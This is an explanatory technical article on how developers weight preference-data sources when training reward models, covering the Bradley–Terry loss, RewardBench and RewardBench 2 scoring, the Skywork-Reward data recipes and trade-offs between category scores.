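# Tuning reward model data mixtures against benchmark category scores

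## Reward models, preference data mixtures and how benchmarks score them

A reward model is a language model adapted to take a prompt and a response and output a number that estimates how good the response is. Developers build reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of training methods behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, and for simpler schemes that pick the best of several drafts. In both cases, another language model, called the policy, writes the responses.

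Reward models learn from comparisons between responses, which developers usually gather from several datasets. Developers often decide how much of each dataset to include by watching benchmark scores, especially those from RewardBench, which tests chat, safety and reasoning separately.

### Training on preference pairs

Each training example is a preference pair, a prompt with two responses. A judge, either a person or a language model, marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. To build the reward model, a developer copies an existing language model and replaces its last layer, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), with a small layer that produces a single number at the end of the response.

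The usual training rule goes back to a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, with y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response to

P(y_c beats y_r) = σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

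The function σ turns any score difference into a number between 0 and 1. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it, the loss follows from choosing the model's parameters so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

ℓ = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ).

If the two responses get equal scores, the loss on the pair is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response leads by two points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by two. The wrongly ordered pair also gets about seven times as much weight in the parameter update as the correctly ordered one, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still orders wrongly or scores nearly equally. Adding ten points to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, because both depend only on the difference between scores. A score of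 3.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

### From one dataset to a mixture

Suppose the pairs come from several sources, numbered k = 1, 2, and so on. Let L_k be the average Bradley–Terry loss on source k. The loss on the whole mixture is then

L = Σ_k w_k L_k,

where the source weights w_k add up to 1. Few developers type in the w_k directly. The weights follow from more mundane decisions, and one formula covers them:

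w_k = c_k e_k n_k / Σ_j c_j e_j n_j.

Here n_k is the number of pairs left in the source after sampling and filtering, e_k is the number of times training passes through them (epochs), and c_k is any multiplier on each pair's loss. If a developer pools all the data without adjustment, e_k and c_k are 1 for every source, so each source's weight is proportional to n_k.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on the Tulu preference mix, which has about 270,000 pairs, combined with the Skywork mix, which has about 80,000. Pooling the pairs gives Tulu 77% of the weight and Skywork 23%. To give the two mixes equal weight, a developer could draw 80,000 Tulu pairs at random, filter Tulu down to its best 80,000, run through Skywork 3.4 times for each pass through Tulu, or multiply the loss on every Skywork pair by 3.4.

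All four routes give w = 0.5, but they don't give the same reward model. Random sampling discards 190,000 comparisons. Filtering discards them too, and because it keeps a particular kind of pair it changes L_k along with w_k. Repetition risks overfitting, which is the reason Lambert gives for the common practice of training for a single epoch, although Malik and colleagues found that a second epoch sometimes helped. (Repeating the whole mixture leaves the weights where they were. Only uneven repetition shifts them.)

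Less visibly, multiplying the loss makes updates erratic when a rare source has a large multiplier, because training uses small random batches. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (2020) analyzes a simplified case in which one group of examples supplies nearly all of the gradient, the signal that moves the parameters. Drawing the group more often and multiplying its loss give the same average gradient but different variances. With the Skywork figures and a target share of one half, the paper's formulas give about 3.4 times as much variance for multiplying the loss as for drawing the group more often.

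A source's effective weight can also differ from its nominal weight, w_k. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighted sum for generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a verdict. Its distillation loss averages over tokens, and critiques run longer in some fields than in others, so equal numbers of prompts can still give unequal shares of the training signal. The Bradley–Terry loss avoids this problem because it counts each pair once, whatever its length. However, under that loss, a source contributes little gradient if the model already separates its pairs by wide margins, even when w_k is large.

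In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) give every preference pair its own weight in the Bradley–Terry loss. Source weights are the special case in which all pairs from one dataset have the same weight.

### Two uses of the finished model

The simpler use is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score:

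j* = argmax over j = 1, …, N of r(x, y_j).

The policy's own parameters stay as they were. Malik and colleagues used N = 16 in their experiments.

The other use changes the policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that has the policy write responses, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, the policy could drift into text unlike anything in the preference data, where the scores no longer mean much. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting policy, π_ref. The goal is to find the policy π that maximises

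E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ),

with prompts x from a training set and responses y from π itself. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The coefficient β sets the price. At β = 0.05, the main setting in the PPO runs of Malik and colleagues, a response whose log-ratio has reached 20 must earn one extra point of reward to pay for itself.

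Best-of-N depends only on which response scores highest. PPO also depends on the size of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving the KL penalty coefficient β.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy, with β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) in place of the reward. Because that quantity ranks responses, a benchmark for reward models can also score a DPO-trained policy.

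### RewardBench

Before 2024, developers mostly checked a reward model on held-out pairs from older preference datasets. Human annotators disagree so often on those pairs that accuracy levels off between 60 and 70%. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench as a replacement, built from pairs in which one response is better for a reason a person can verify, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. It has 2,985 items in four categories.

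| Category | Items | Subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | AlpacaEval Easy (100), Length (95), Hard (95); MT-Bench Easy (28), Medium (40) |
| Chat Hard | 456 | MT-Bench Hard (37); LLMBar Natural (100); LLMBar adversarial: Neighbor (134), GPTInst (92), GPTOut (47), Manual (46) |
| Safety | 740 | Refusals Dangerous (100), Refusals Offensive (100); XSTest Should Refuse (154), Should Respond (250); Do-Not-Answer (136) |
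| Reasoning | 1,431 | PRM Math (447); HumanEvalPack code in C++, Go, JavaScript, Java, Python and Rust (164 each) |

The Chat category pairs clearly good responses with clearly worse ones, taken from two tests of open-ended conversation. Most of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, a collection designed to fool automatic judges, where the rejected response often reads well but answers a slightly different question. In Safety, the better response is usually a refusal, except in the XSTest Should Respond subset, where the prompts only sound dangerous and the better response answers them. A reward model that always scored the refusal higher would therefore win only 490 of the 740 Safety items. The Reasoning category pairs a correct solution with a faulty one, and in the code subsets the two may differ by only a token or two.

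The reward model scores the chosen and rejected responses separately, and an item counts as a win if the chosen response scores higher. Random scores would win 50% of items. A subset's accuracy is its share of wins. For Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, the category score is the average of subset accuracies weighted by their number of prompts, which equals total wins divided by total items. For Reasoning, Lambert and colleagues increase the weight of the 447 mathematics items so that together they count as much as the 984 code items.

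Two versions of the overall score are in use. The original includes a fifth group, Prior Sets, which contains four older preference test sets with about 17,200 items in total. Its score is the unweighted mean of the four accuracies, and it enters the total at half weight. For ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the leading open model in the 2024 results, the overall score is (96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0. Other developers leave out Prior Sets and take the mean of the four main categories, which gives the same model 90.8. *HelpSteer2* (2024) omits Prior Sets on the grounds that these test sets favour models trained on the matching training data and that several models have no score on them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) also uses the four-category mean.

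Averaging by category makes some items affect the overall score far more than others. In the four-category mean, getting one more Chat item right adds 0.07 points to the overall score, while getting one more code item right adds 0.013. A developer trying to raise the total therefore gains about as much from two more correct Chat items as from eleven more correct code items.

### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, in June 2025. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. It has 1,865 prompts in six categories, called domains. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, whereas the first RewardBench largely reused material from existing tests.

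| Category | Prompts | What sets the correct response apart |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual error |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the right answer |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses, or complies, as a written rubric requires |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question as asked, not an altered version |
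| Ties | 102 | Several responses are correct, and all should outscore the wrong ones |

In every category except Ties, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. The reward model gets a point only if it scores the correct response highest, so random scoring gives an expected accuracy of 25%.

One of the Math items asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct response says it is acute and scalene, and the three incorrect ones call it obtuse. Suppose a reward model gives the correct response 2.1 and the others 1.4, 2.6 and −0.3. The model ranks the correct response above two of the three incorrect ones, but it gets 0 for the item because the remaining one has the highest score. If the 2.6 had been 1.9, the model would have gotten 1. Best-of-N uses the same argmax rule, so a system choosing among these four responses with the first set of scores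 would have told the user that the triangle is obtuse.

Ties needs its own scoring because a question such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers. The category score is a weighted combination of two tests. The first is whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and the second is whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. If red, green and blue score 3.0, 2.6 and 2.5 while brown scores 1.0, the gap is 1.5 and the spread is 0.5, so the model passes both tests. If brown scores 2.3 instead, the gap shrinks to 0.2 and the model passes only the first. In PPO, a reward model that fails in this way would give a policy a larger increase in reward for switching from "blue" to "red" than for switching from "brown" to "blue".

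The overall score is the unweighted average of the six category scores, so each item in a small category affects it more than an item in a large one, as in the first benchmark. An item in precise instruction following moves the total about three times as much as an item in Focus. Models have also had the most trouble with precise instruction following. The best model in the 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1 overall but scored 66.3 in that category. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which covers 188 models on a slightly smaller set of 1,824 items, lists the benchmark as not saturated.

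### The tuning loop

Developers tune a mixture in a loop. They set each data source's weight in the loss, train a reward model, check its benchmark score in each category, shift weight towards the sources that seem to help where scores are low, and train again. Malik and colleagues put a full run of RewardBench 2 at about eight minutes for a typical model with 8 billion parameters, whereas testing the same reward model through PPO requires training and evaluating a policy each time.

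Tuning a data mixture against benchmark scores is economical because it involves no policy, but that is also its weakness. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey of methods for choosing training data, warns that badly calibrated weights can overemphasise narrow signals and weaken broader generalisation. When Lambert and colleagues published the first RewardBench, they named the link between its scores and usefulness in RLHF as a crucial next step. A five-point gain on Chat Hard means that the reward model orders more of the category's 456 pairs correctly, but it doesn't establish that a policy trained or selected with that model will write better responses.

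## How source weights are chosen to raise category scores

In October 2024, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, from the Chinese company Skywork AI, led the RewardBench leaderboard. It was trained on about 82,000 preference pairs, when developers commonly used several hundred thousand or more. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) explains how the pairs were chosen and gives the number from each source, from which the source weights can be calculated.

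### The Skywork-Reward recipe

The team wanted a small collection of public data that covered the skills RLHF is supposed to improve, particularly math and code. It started from seven datasets, including four from Magpie, in which Llama models wrote both the prompts and the responses. ArmoRM, a reward model near the top of RewardBench, scored five responses to each prompt, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses. Magpie prompts carry task labels, so the team could pick out math and code, the subjects of RewardBench's Reasoning category.

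OffsetBias comes close to being training data for Chat Hard, since its rejected responses look well formed but contain a specific error. WildGuardMix has harmful and harmless prompts, with refusals and compliant answers to both. The team marked the refusal as chosen for harmful prompts and the compliant answer as chosen for harmless ones, which matches the two kinds of item in the Safety category. HelpSteer2 supplies human ratings of ordinary conversations, and it had already helped to produce an earlier leader on RewardBench. (Liu and colleagues describe the sources by skill and by the biases they correct. Matching them to RewardBench categories is an inference, though not a difficult one.)

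The seven datasets together contained about 378,000 pairs, 93% of them from Magpie and about 2% from OffsetBias. The team worried that Magpie would dominate the mixture, so they reduced the number of Magpie pairs in two steps.

The team first adjusted Magpie's quality scores. Each pair's score was the average of the ArmoRM scores for its two responses. ArmoRM often rated the Air dataset, written by Llama 3 8B, above the Pro datasets, written by 70B models. The team attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM. It subtracted 0.1 from every Air score and 0.05 from every score in the older of the two Pro datasets, so that data from stronger models ranked higher. It did not search for the best offsets.

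The team then kept the top 30% of math pairs, the top 30% of code pairs and the top 10% of everything else. The final counts imply that Magpie originally held about 99,000 math pairs, 27,000 code pairs and 217,000 others, so math's share of Magpie rose from 29% to 50%. The team also thinned WildGuardMix, keeping only adversarial pairs that an earlier version of the reward model ranked correctly.

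| Source | Pairs kept | Share of mixture | Likely target category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie, math | 29,657 | 36.2% | Reasoning |
| Magpie, code | 8,193 | 10.0% | Reasoning |
| Magpie, other tasks | 21,689 | 26.5% | Chat |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10.4% | Chat Hard |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 8.8% | Chat |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8.2% | Safety |
| Total | 81,973 | | |

Magpie still supplies 73% of the pairs. OffsetBias now has almost five times its former weight, although the team added no pairs to it. Math and code together make up 46% of the mixture, while the category they target accounts for a quarter of the overall score.

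Combined with the cut-offs, the seemingly minor offsets almost eliminated two datasets. Air fell from about 98,000 pairs to 42, and the older Pro dataset fell from the same size to 2,030. Magpie Ultra, which was written by Llama 3.1 405B, kept more than half of its 50,000 pairs. Liu and colleagues report that the offsets worked in practice but do not name the scores they checked. RewardBench is the only public benchmark in their results.

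### What happened to the category scores

For comparison, the team trained reward models on a mixture from RLHFlow, an open-source RLHF project. The mixture has about 700,000 pairs from eight sources: HH-RLHF, SHP, HelpSteer, PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback, UltraInteract, Distilabel-Capybara and Distilabel-Orca. Language models wrote about 90% of the responses, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of the labels. The team also trained on its own unfiltered set of 378,000 pairs.

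| Base model | Training pairs | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | RLHFlow, 700,000 | 86.9 | 98.0 | 67.3 | 89.4 | 93.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unfiltered, 378,000 | 91.8 | 94.6 | 84.5 | 91.5 | 96.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Final, 82,000 | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | RLHFlow, 700,000 | 88.1 | 97.5 | 71.7 | 90.0 | 93.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Unfiltered, 378,000 | 92.6 | 94.4 | 87.5 | 91.9 | 96.7 |
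| Gemma 2 27B | Final, 82,000 | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |

Most of the improvement is in Chat Hard. On Llama, the final mixture scores 20 points higher in that category than RLHFlow's mixture, a difference of about 91 of the 456 items. This accounts for 5 of the 5.6 points gained in the average. The Chat score falls from 98.0 to 95.8.

Most of the gain also came from the choice of sources, before any filtering. Replacing the RLHFlow data with the unfiltered pool raised the average by 4.9 points on Llama and 4.5 on Gemma. Filtering with offsets and percentages added another 0.7 points on Llama and 1.2 on Gemma. Reasoning fell slightly on both base models, even though filtering raised the share of math and code. The number of math pairs had fallen by 70%, which may have counteracted their larger share. The changes from filtering are small, and there is only one score per model. The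 1.2 points that Llama regained on Chat amount to about four items.

RLHFlow's mixture differs from Skywork's in its sources, judges and size, so it is hard to say which decision produced which gain. OffsetBias is an obvious candidate for the jump in Chat Hard. An earlier 8B reward model from the OffsetBias team scored 81.8 in that category, well above the RLHFlow run's 67.3. But Liu and colleagues did not train a model on their mixture without OffsetBias, so this explanation remains a guess.

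The comparison between 378,000 pairs and 82,000 doesn't isolate a single cause either, because the two sets differ in size, average quality, the share of math and code, and the weight of the small sources. The paper doesn't include a run on 82,000 pairs drawn at random from the pool, which would have isolated the effect of size. It also doesn't include a run that keeps the best 17% of every Magpie task, which would have cut Magpie to about the same size without favouring math and code.

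Training length differs too. The team trained on the 378,000 pairs for two epochs to match the number of parameter updates in the other runs. At its batch size of 128, that makes about 5,900 updates, close to the 5,500 from one pass through 700,000 pairs. Two epochs on the final set make only about 1,300. The smaller mixture scored higher with far less training, but this means that the runs differ in more than their data. The team did rule out one easy alternative, since none of the seven other loss functions it tried on Gemma beat the Bradley–Terry loss on average.

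### Forty million pairs and seven benchmarks

By 2025, higher scores on RewardBench no longer reliably came with higher scores on newer benchmarks. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, changed both the data and the yardstick. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, and they compared reward models by their average over seven benchmarks:

- RewardBench and RewardBench 2;
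- RM-Bench, which tests whether a model notices small errors despite differences in style;
- RMB, which covers 49 real-world tasks and includes best-of-N items;
- JudgeBench, with difficult questions of knowledge, reasoning, math and code;
- PPE Preference, built from human votes on the Chatbot Arena website, and PPE Correctness, built from questions with checkable answers.

The new method has no 30% or 10% rule. The mixture grows out of the reward model's mistakes.

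Curation begins with the 2024 mixture, after removing pairs whose prompts overlap with RewardBench. Language models describe each pair by its task, how objective and controversial the comparison is, and what a good response needs. Human annotators then check a portion of the pairs using search engines and language models. Their verdicts form a "gold" set for testing, and pairs labelled by language models form a "silver" set for training.

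The team repeated the same loop eight times. It trained a reward model on the silver pairs, tested it on the gold pairs, and searched the unverified data for pairs similar to those the model handled badly. If p is the probability that the model gives to the response people preferred, the number of similar pairs to fetch is

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = ⌈8(1 − p)⌉ if p > 0.5,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A gold pair that the model gets wrong brings in up to eight new ones. One that it gets right with p = 0.7 brings in three, and with p = 0.95 only one. Language models label the new pairs after seeing similar gold pairs as examples. A kind of question on which the model keeps failing therefore gains weight in the next round, even if no benchmark has a category for it.

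This stage produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, the team filtered the remaining tens of millions without human help. They trained another reward model on only the human-verified pairs, then kept a pair if its original label agreed with that model and with either the best model from the first stage or the language-model judges. About 26 million pairs remained after both stages.

The task shares came out very different from those of 2024. By the labels assigned in the first stage, 40% of the collection is information seeking, 33% is coding and only 7.5% is math. The 8B model trained on it still improved on its predecessor almost everywhere, though both start from Llama 3.1 8B. The average over the seven benchmarks rose from 69.1 to 85.8, and the RM-Bench score rose from 64.7 to 92.8. The RewardBench score rose only from 93.1 to 96.4, so a team watching that benchmark alone would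 have seen a fifth of the average gain.

### Which parts of the new method mattered

Liu and colleagues ran their data ablations on an early version of the collection with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the reward model over the one trained on the starting data. With curation, scores kept rising as data grew, mostly in the second stage. Training on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the total, was enough for an 8B model to outscore the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters.

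Human labels made the largest difference. In the first round of the loop, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs added 0.9 points compared with filtering without them.

The labelling method also mattered. Human labels raised the average score from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they had descriptions of each pair, and to 74.2 when they had search engines and other tools. Each group of labels covered a different subset of the data, and results had already differed by up to 0.6 points between subsets, so the 0.4-point gain may be noise. The 3.2-point gain is well outside that range.

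When Liu and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in some of the discarded pairs and added those pairs back, the 8B model's average rose from 85.8 to 88.6. They did not check the reversed labels further and caution that some may be wrong.

None of these experiments varied the source weights while holding curation fixed. In the closest comparison, the team trained each reward model on a single public dataset, using the same method for all. The table lists the main sources of the 2024 mixture, then some larger collections.

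| Training data | RewardBench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie Air | 87.8 | 66.8 |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | 87.7 | 67.0 |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3) | 87.4 | 66.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | 83.7 | 63.6 |
| WildGuardMix | 80.2 | 63.0 |
| OffsetBias | 68.5 | 57.9 |
| Magpie Ultra | 68.1 | 55.5 |
| RLHFlow, 700,000 pairs | 85.6 | 68.7 |
| OLMo 2 1B preference mix | 84.2 | 69.4 |
| All datasets combined | 79.5 | 68.9 |

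These results cast some doubt on the 2024 offsets. Air, reduced to 42 pairs for coming from a weak model, does about as well as the newer Pro dataset, and Ultra, which supplied a third of the final mixture, does worst. The test isn't quite fair to the earlier choice, because it uses each dataset whole, whereas the mixture took only Ultra's best-scoring pairs. OffsetBias also does badly alone, as one might expect of 8,500 pairs aimed at a narrow weakness, but it may still be valuable in a mixture. Still, the results don't support the assumption that stronger models write better preference data.

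A different benchmark would also have led to a different choice of data. Magpie Air scores 3.6 points higher than the OLMo mix on RewardBench but 2.6 points lower on the wider average. Pooling all the data gives a lower RewardBench score than using any one of the three 100,000-pair Magpie datasets alone.

### Other mixtures since 2025

Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) set the mix of domains in *HelpSteer3-Preference* when they commissioned its human annotations. Its 40,476 samples are 46% general, 22% code, 20% multilingual and 12% STEM. They dropped RewardBench as a guide because the best models already scored above 95% and because formatting reveals the preferred response in some items, such as math items where only the chosen response puts its answer in a box. They used RM-Bench and JudgeBench instead and trained Llama 3.3 70B on different combinations of subsets, which is equivalent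 to setting some source weights to zero.

| Subsets used | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench | JudgeBench, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 82.4 | 66.8 | 69.4 | 59.5 |
| General, STEM, code | 79.9 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 66.7 |
| All four | 78.5 | 66.1 | 68.9 | 71.4 |
| STEM | 78.4 | 68.5 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| Code | 73.5 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 54.8 |

The model trained on all the data did not score best on either benchmark. More surprisingly, the model trained only on code did worse on code than the one trained only on STEM. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because they had told annotators to reward readable comments and good coding style, while both benchmarks test only whether the program works. A developer who saw a low code score and added more of this code data could easily have lowered the score further. Small gaps between the JudgeBench coding scores mean little, however, because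 the scores move in steps of about 2.4 points, which implies only some 42 items.

Wang and colleagues also trained the same base model on three public datasets from other releases. The model trained on the Skywork pairs scored 73.6 on RM-Bench. The one trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, which has about a ninth as many samples, scored 77.3, and the one trained on data from the developers of the reward model INF-ORM scored 76.3. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), INF-ORM's data are the Skywork pairs, each with a weight based on GPT-4o's estimate of how much better the chosen response is. Reweighting the pairs without changing their sources thus seems to have raised the score by nearly 3 points.

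Many later developers have used the whole Skywork mixture and added to it. Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, combined it with HelpSteer3 (for breadth), about 8,000 code pairs and 10,000 math pairs. They valued Skywork for safety and instruction following, even though math is its largest component. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses 130,000 samples, mostly from Skywork and UltraFeedback. As late as November 2026, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes Skywork as a "reliable backbone" for a pool of about 109,000 pairs from four sources. The percentages one team picked in 2024 therefore still shape new reward models, as do the mixture's weaknesses. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a Gemma 2 9B model trained on the unmodified mixture scores 87.6 on RM-Bench's easy items and 42.4 on the hard ones, where the wrong response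 has the more attractive style.

Developers set other shares according to the data they can get. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, train generative reward models partly on human-written critiques, which are expensive. *EnGRICH* (2026) follows their mixture design with 60,000 pairs across six fields, from math to creative writing, and fixes the share with human critiques at one in five.

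*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* also filters by agreement. It has a large Qwen model judge every pair and drops those where the verdict contradicts the original label. *RightDiff* (2026), which starts from a similar pool, selects by difficulty for its final round of training. It has the partly trained reward model judge each pair eight times and takes 5,000 pairs that the model gets right two to six times. Each source's share of that round therefore depends on which pairs the model still judges inconsistently, and is not set directly.

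## Why raising one category can lower another

Changing a mixture to raise one category score usually moves the other scores too. In the cleanest comparison, Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the Tulu mix, the Skywork mix and the two pooled, starting from the same base models each time. The table gives RewardBench 2 scores for reward models trained from three of those base models. Tulu 8B SFT is a Llama model that has been trained on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

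| Base model | Data | Focus | Safety | Factuality | Math | Precise IF | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 71.3 | 81.1 | 74.3 | 62.3 | 35.6 | 56.1 | 63.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 93.7 | 88.0 | 62.9 | 60.7 | 37.5 | 57.5 | 66.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Both | 88.9 | 89.8 | 73.3 | 57.9 | 38.8 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 76.2 | 86.7 | 75.4 | 63.9 | 45.0 | 69.1 | 69.4 |
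| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork | 92.3 | 92.0 | 62.5 | 66.7 | 38.1 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 90.7 | 89.6 | 74.3 | 61.7 | 44.4 | 76.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | 76.0 | 78.4 | 69.1 | 64.5 | 31.9 | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Skywork | 83.4 | 83.6 | 60.6 | 71.6 | 31.9 | 56.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Both | 81.4 | 79.8 | 74.7 | 71.6 | 44.4 | 87.6 | 73.3 |

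On Tulu 8B SFT, switching from Tulu to Skywork data raises Focus by 22.4 points and Safety by 6.9, and lowers Factuality by 11.4. Focus and Safety rise and Factuality falls on all five base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The remaining categories rise on some base models and fall on others.

Pooling the mixes gives the best average every time. Skywork supplies only 23% of the pooled pairs, yet the pool keeps between 73% and 90% of the Focus gain, depending on the base model. Factuality stays within about a point of the Tulu-only score or exceeds it. A developer can therefore gain in one skill without a proportional loss in the other. However, Math on Tulu 8B SFT and on Llama falls below the score from either mix alone, though only by four or five items.

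For math, the choice of base model matters more than the choice of data. Qwen with the pooled data scores 71.6, above the 69.9 of a reward model ten times its size built on Llama 3.1 70B. The Qwen model also has the lowest Safety score of any model trained on the pool. With the same mixture, starting from Tulu checkpoints later in post-training than the SFT one raises Factuality by 2 to 3 points and lowers Safety by more than 3.

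Training length can change category scores as much as data can. When Malik and colleagues trained the Qwen model for a second epoch on the Tulu mix, its average barely changed, from 63.4 to 63.7, but Focus rose from 63.2 to 76.0 and Ties from 47.5 to 62.4, while Safety fell from 88.0 to 78.4 and Math from 70.5 to 64.5. The table includes this two-epoch model because it shows the run with the best average for each combination. Most of Qwen's apparent 7-point math gain from Skywork data disappears if the one-epoch model is used instead. The Focus gap varies less with training length. On Tulu 8B SFT, it stays between 19 and 23 points after one, two or three epochs, whereas the Factuality gap ranges from 2 to 11.

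### What the unweighted average assumes

On Tulu 8B SFT, the Skywork mix beats the Tulu mix by 66.7 to 63.5. Without Focus, the averages over the other five categories are

Tulu: (74.3 + 35.6 + 62.3 + 81.1 + 56.1) / 5 = 61.9,

Skywork: (62.9 + 37.5 + 60.7 + 88.0 + 57.5) / 5 = 61.3.

The order reverses, as it also does on Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but not on the later Tulu checkpoints. A developer whose policy already sticks to the question would gain little from the 22 points in Focus, yet would be choosing the mixture mostly because of them.

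In an unweighted average, a one-point gain in Focus offsets a one-point loss in Factuality. This weighting follows from the number of categories and how the benchmark's designers divided them, not from a policy's intended use. For a policy that answers medical questions, a developer might well weight Factuality three times as heavily as each other category. The Tulu mix would then have the higher average on Tulu 8B SFT, since the two mixes tie when Factuality has about 2.7 times the weight of each other category.

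### Safety against general preference

The Skywork team found a trade-off when it added safety data to its 2024 mixture. An early reward model, trained on the other sources, already ranked most of the ordinary WildGuardMix pairs correctly, so the team dropped them. It then added the adversarial pairs, whose prompts disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look suspicious. Liu and colleagues report that this lowered general preference accuracy more than it improved safety on their internal validation set. To fix this, the team kept only the adversarial pairs that the early model had ranked correctly. Safety still improved, and the drop in general accuracy became negligible.

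Training only on pairs the model already ranked correctly may have helped because the Bradley–Terry loss gives wrongly ranked pairs the most weight in each update. The filter therefore removed the pairs that would have changed the model most. It may also have removed labelling errors, because a model that ranks a mislabelled pair correctly is marked wrong. Liu and colleagues didn't test which effect mattered.

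Their comparison of loss functions shows a similar trade-off with the data held fixed. On Gemma 2 27B, the Bradley–Terry loss scores 95.8 on RewardBench's Chat category and 92.0 on Safety. Cross-entropy has the highest Safety score of the eight losses, 94.0, and the lowest Chat score, 74.9. Compared with Bradley–Terry, it gets about 15 more Safety items right and 75 fewer Chat items. The loss with the second-highest Safety score, 93.3, also has the second-lowest Chat score, 90.2.

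Cross-entropy replaces the comparison with two separate judgments:

ℓ = −log σ( r(x, y_c) ) − log( 1 − σ( r(x, y_r) ) ).

Cross-entropy pushes the score of every chosen response above zero and every rejected one below. This suits refusals of harmful requests, which can be judged right or wrong without a comparison. In ordinary conversation, a decent answer may lose to an excellent one in one pair and beat a poor one in another. Bradley–Terry can fit both results, while cross-entropy pushes the decent answer's score down in the first pair and up in the second. Liu and colleagues leave the cause open, but this difference would explain the pattern.

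### Conflicting labels

All categories share one set of parameters, so training on one source also changes the scores of responses unlike any in that source. For a small gradient step of size η on source A, the loss on source B changes by about −η g_A · g_B, where g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two losses. When the gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the loss on B rises.

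Contradictory labels are the simplest way to produce such gradients. Suppose two sources contain the same kind of comparison, but annotators for one preferred the fuller answer and annotators for the other preferred the more cautious one. If w is the weight of the pairs favouring the fuller answer, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when that answer leads by

Δ = log( w / (1 − w) ).

At w = 0.77 the lead is 1.2, and at w = 0.5 it is zero. Ranking accuracy depends only on the sign of the lead, so moving w from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the scores only slightly but flips every such item. In a category whose labels match the other source, the model then ranks all of these items wrongly. The model can match both sources only if something in the prompt or the responses indicates which standard applies.

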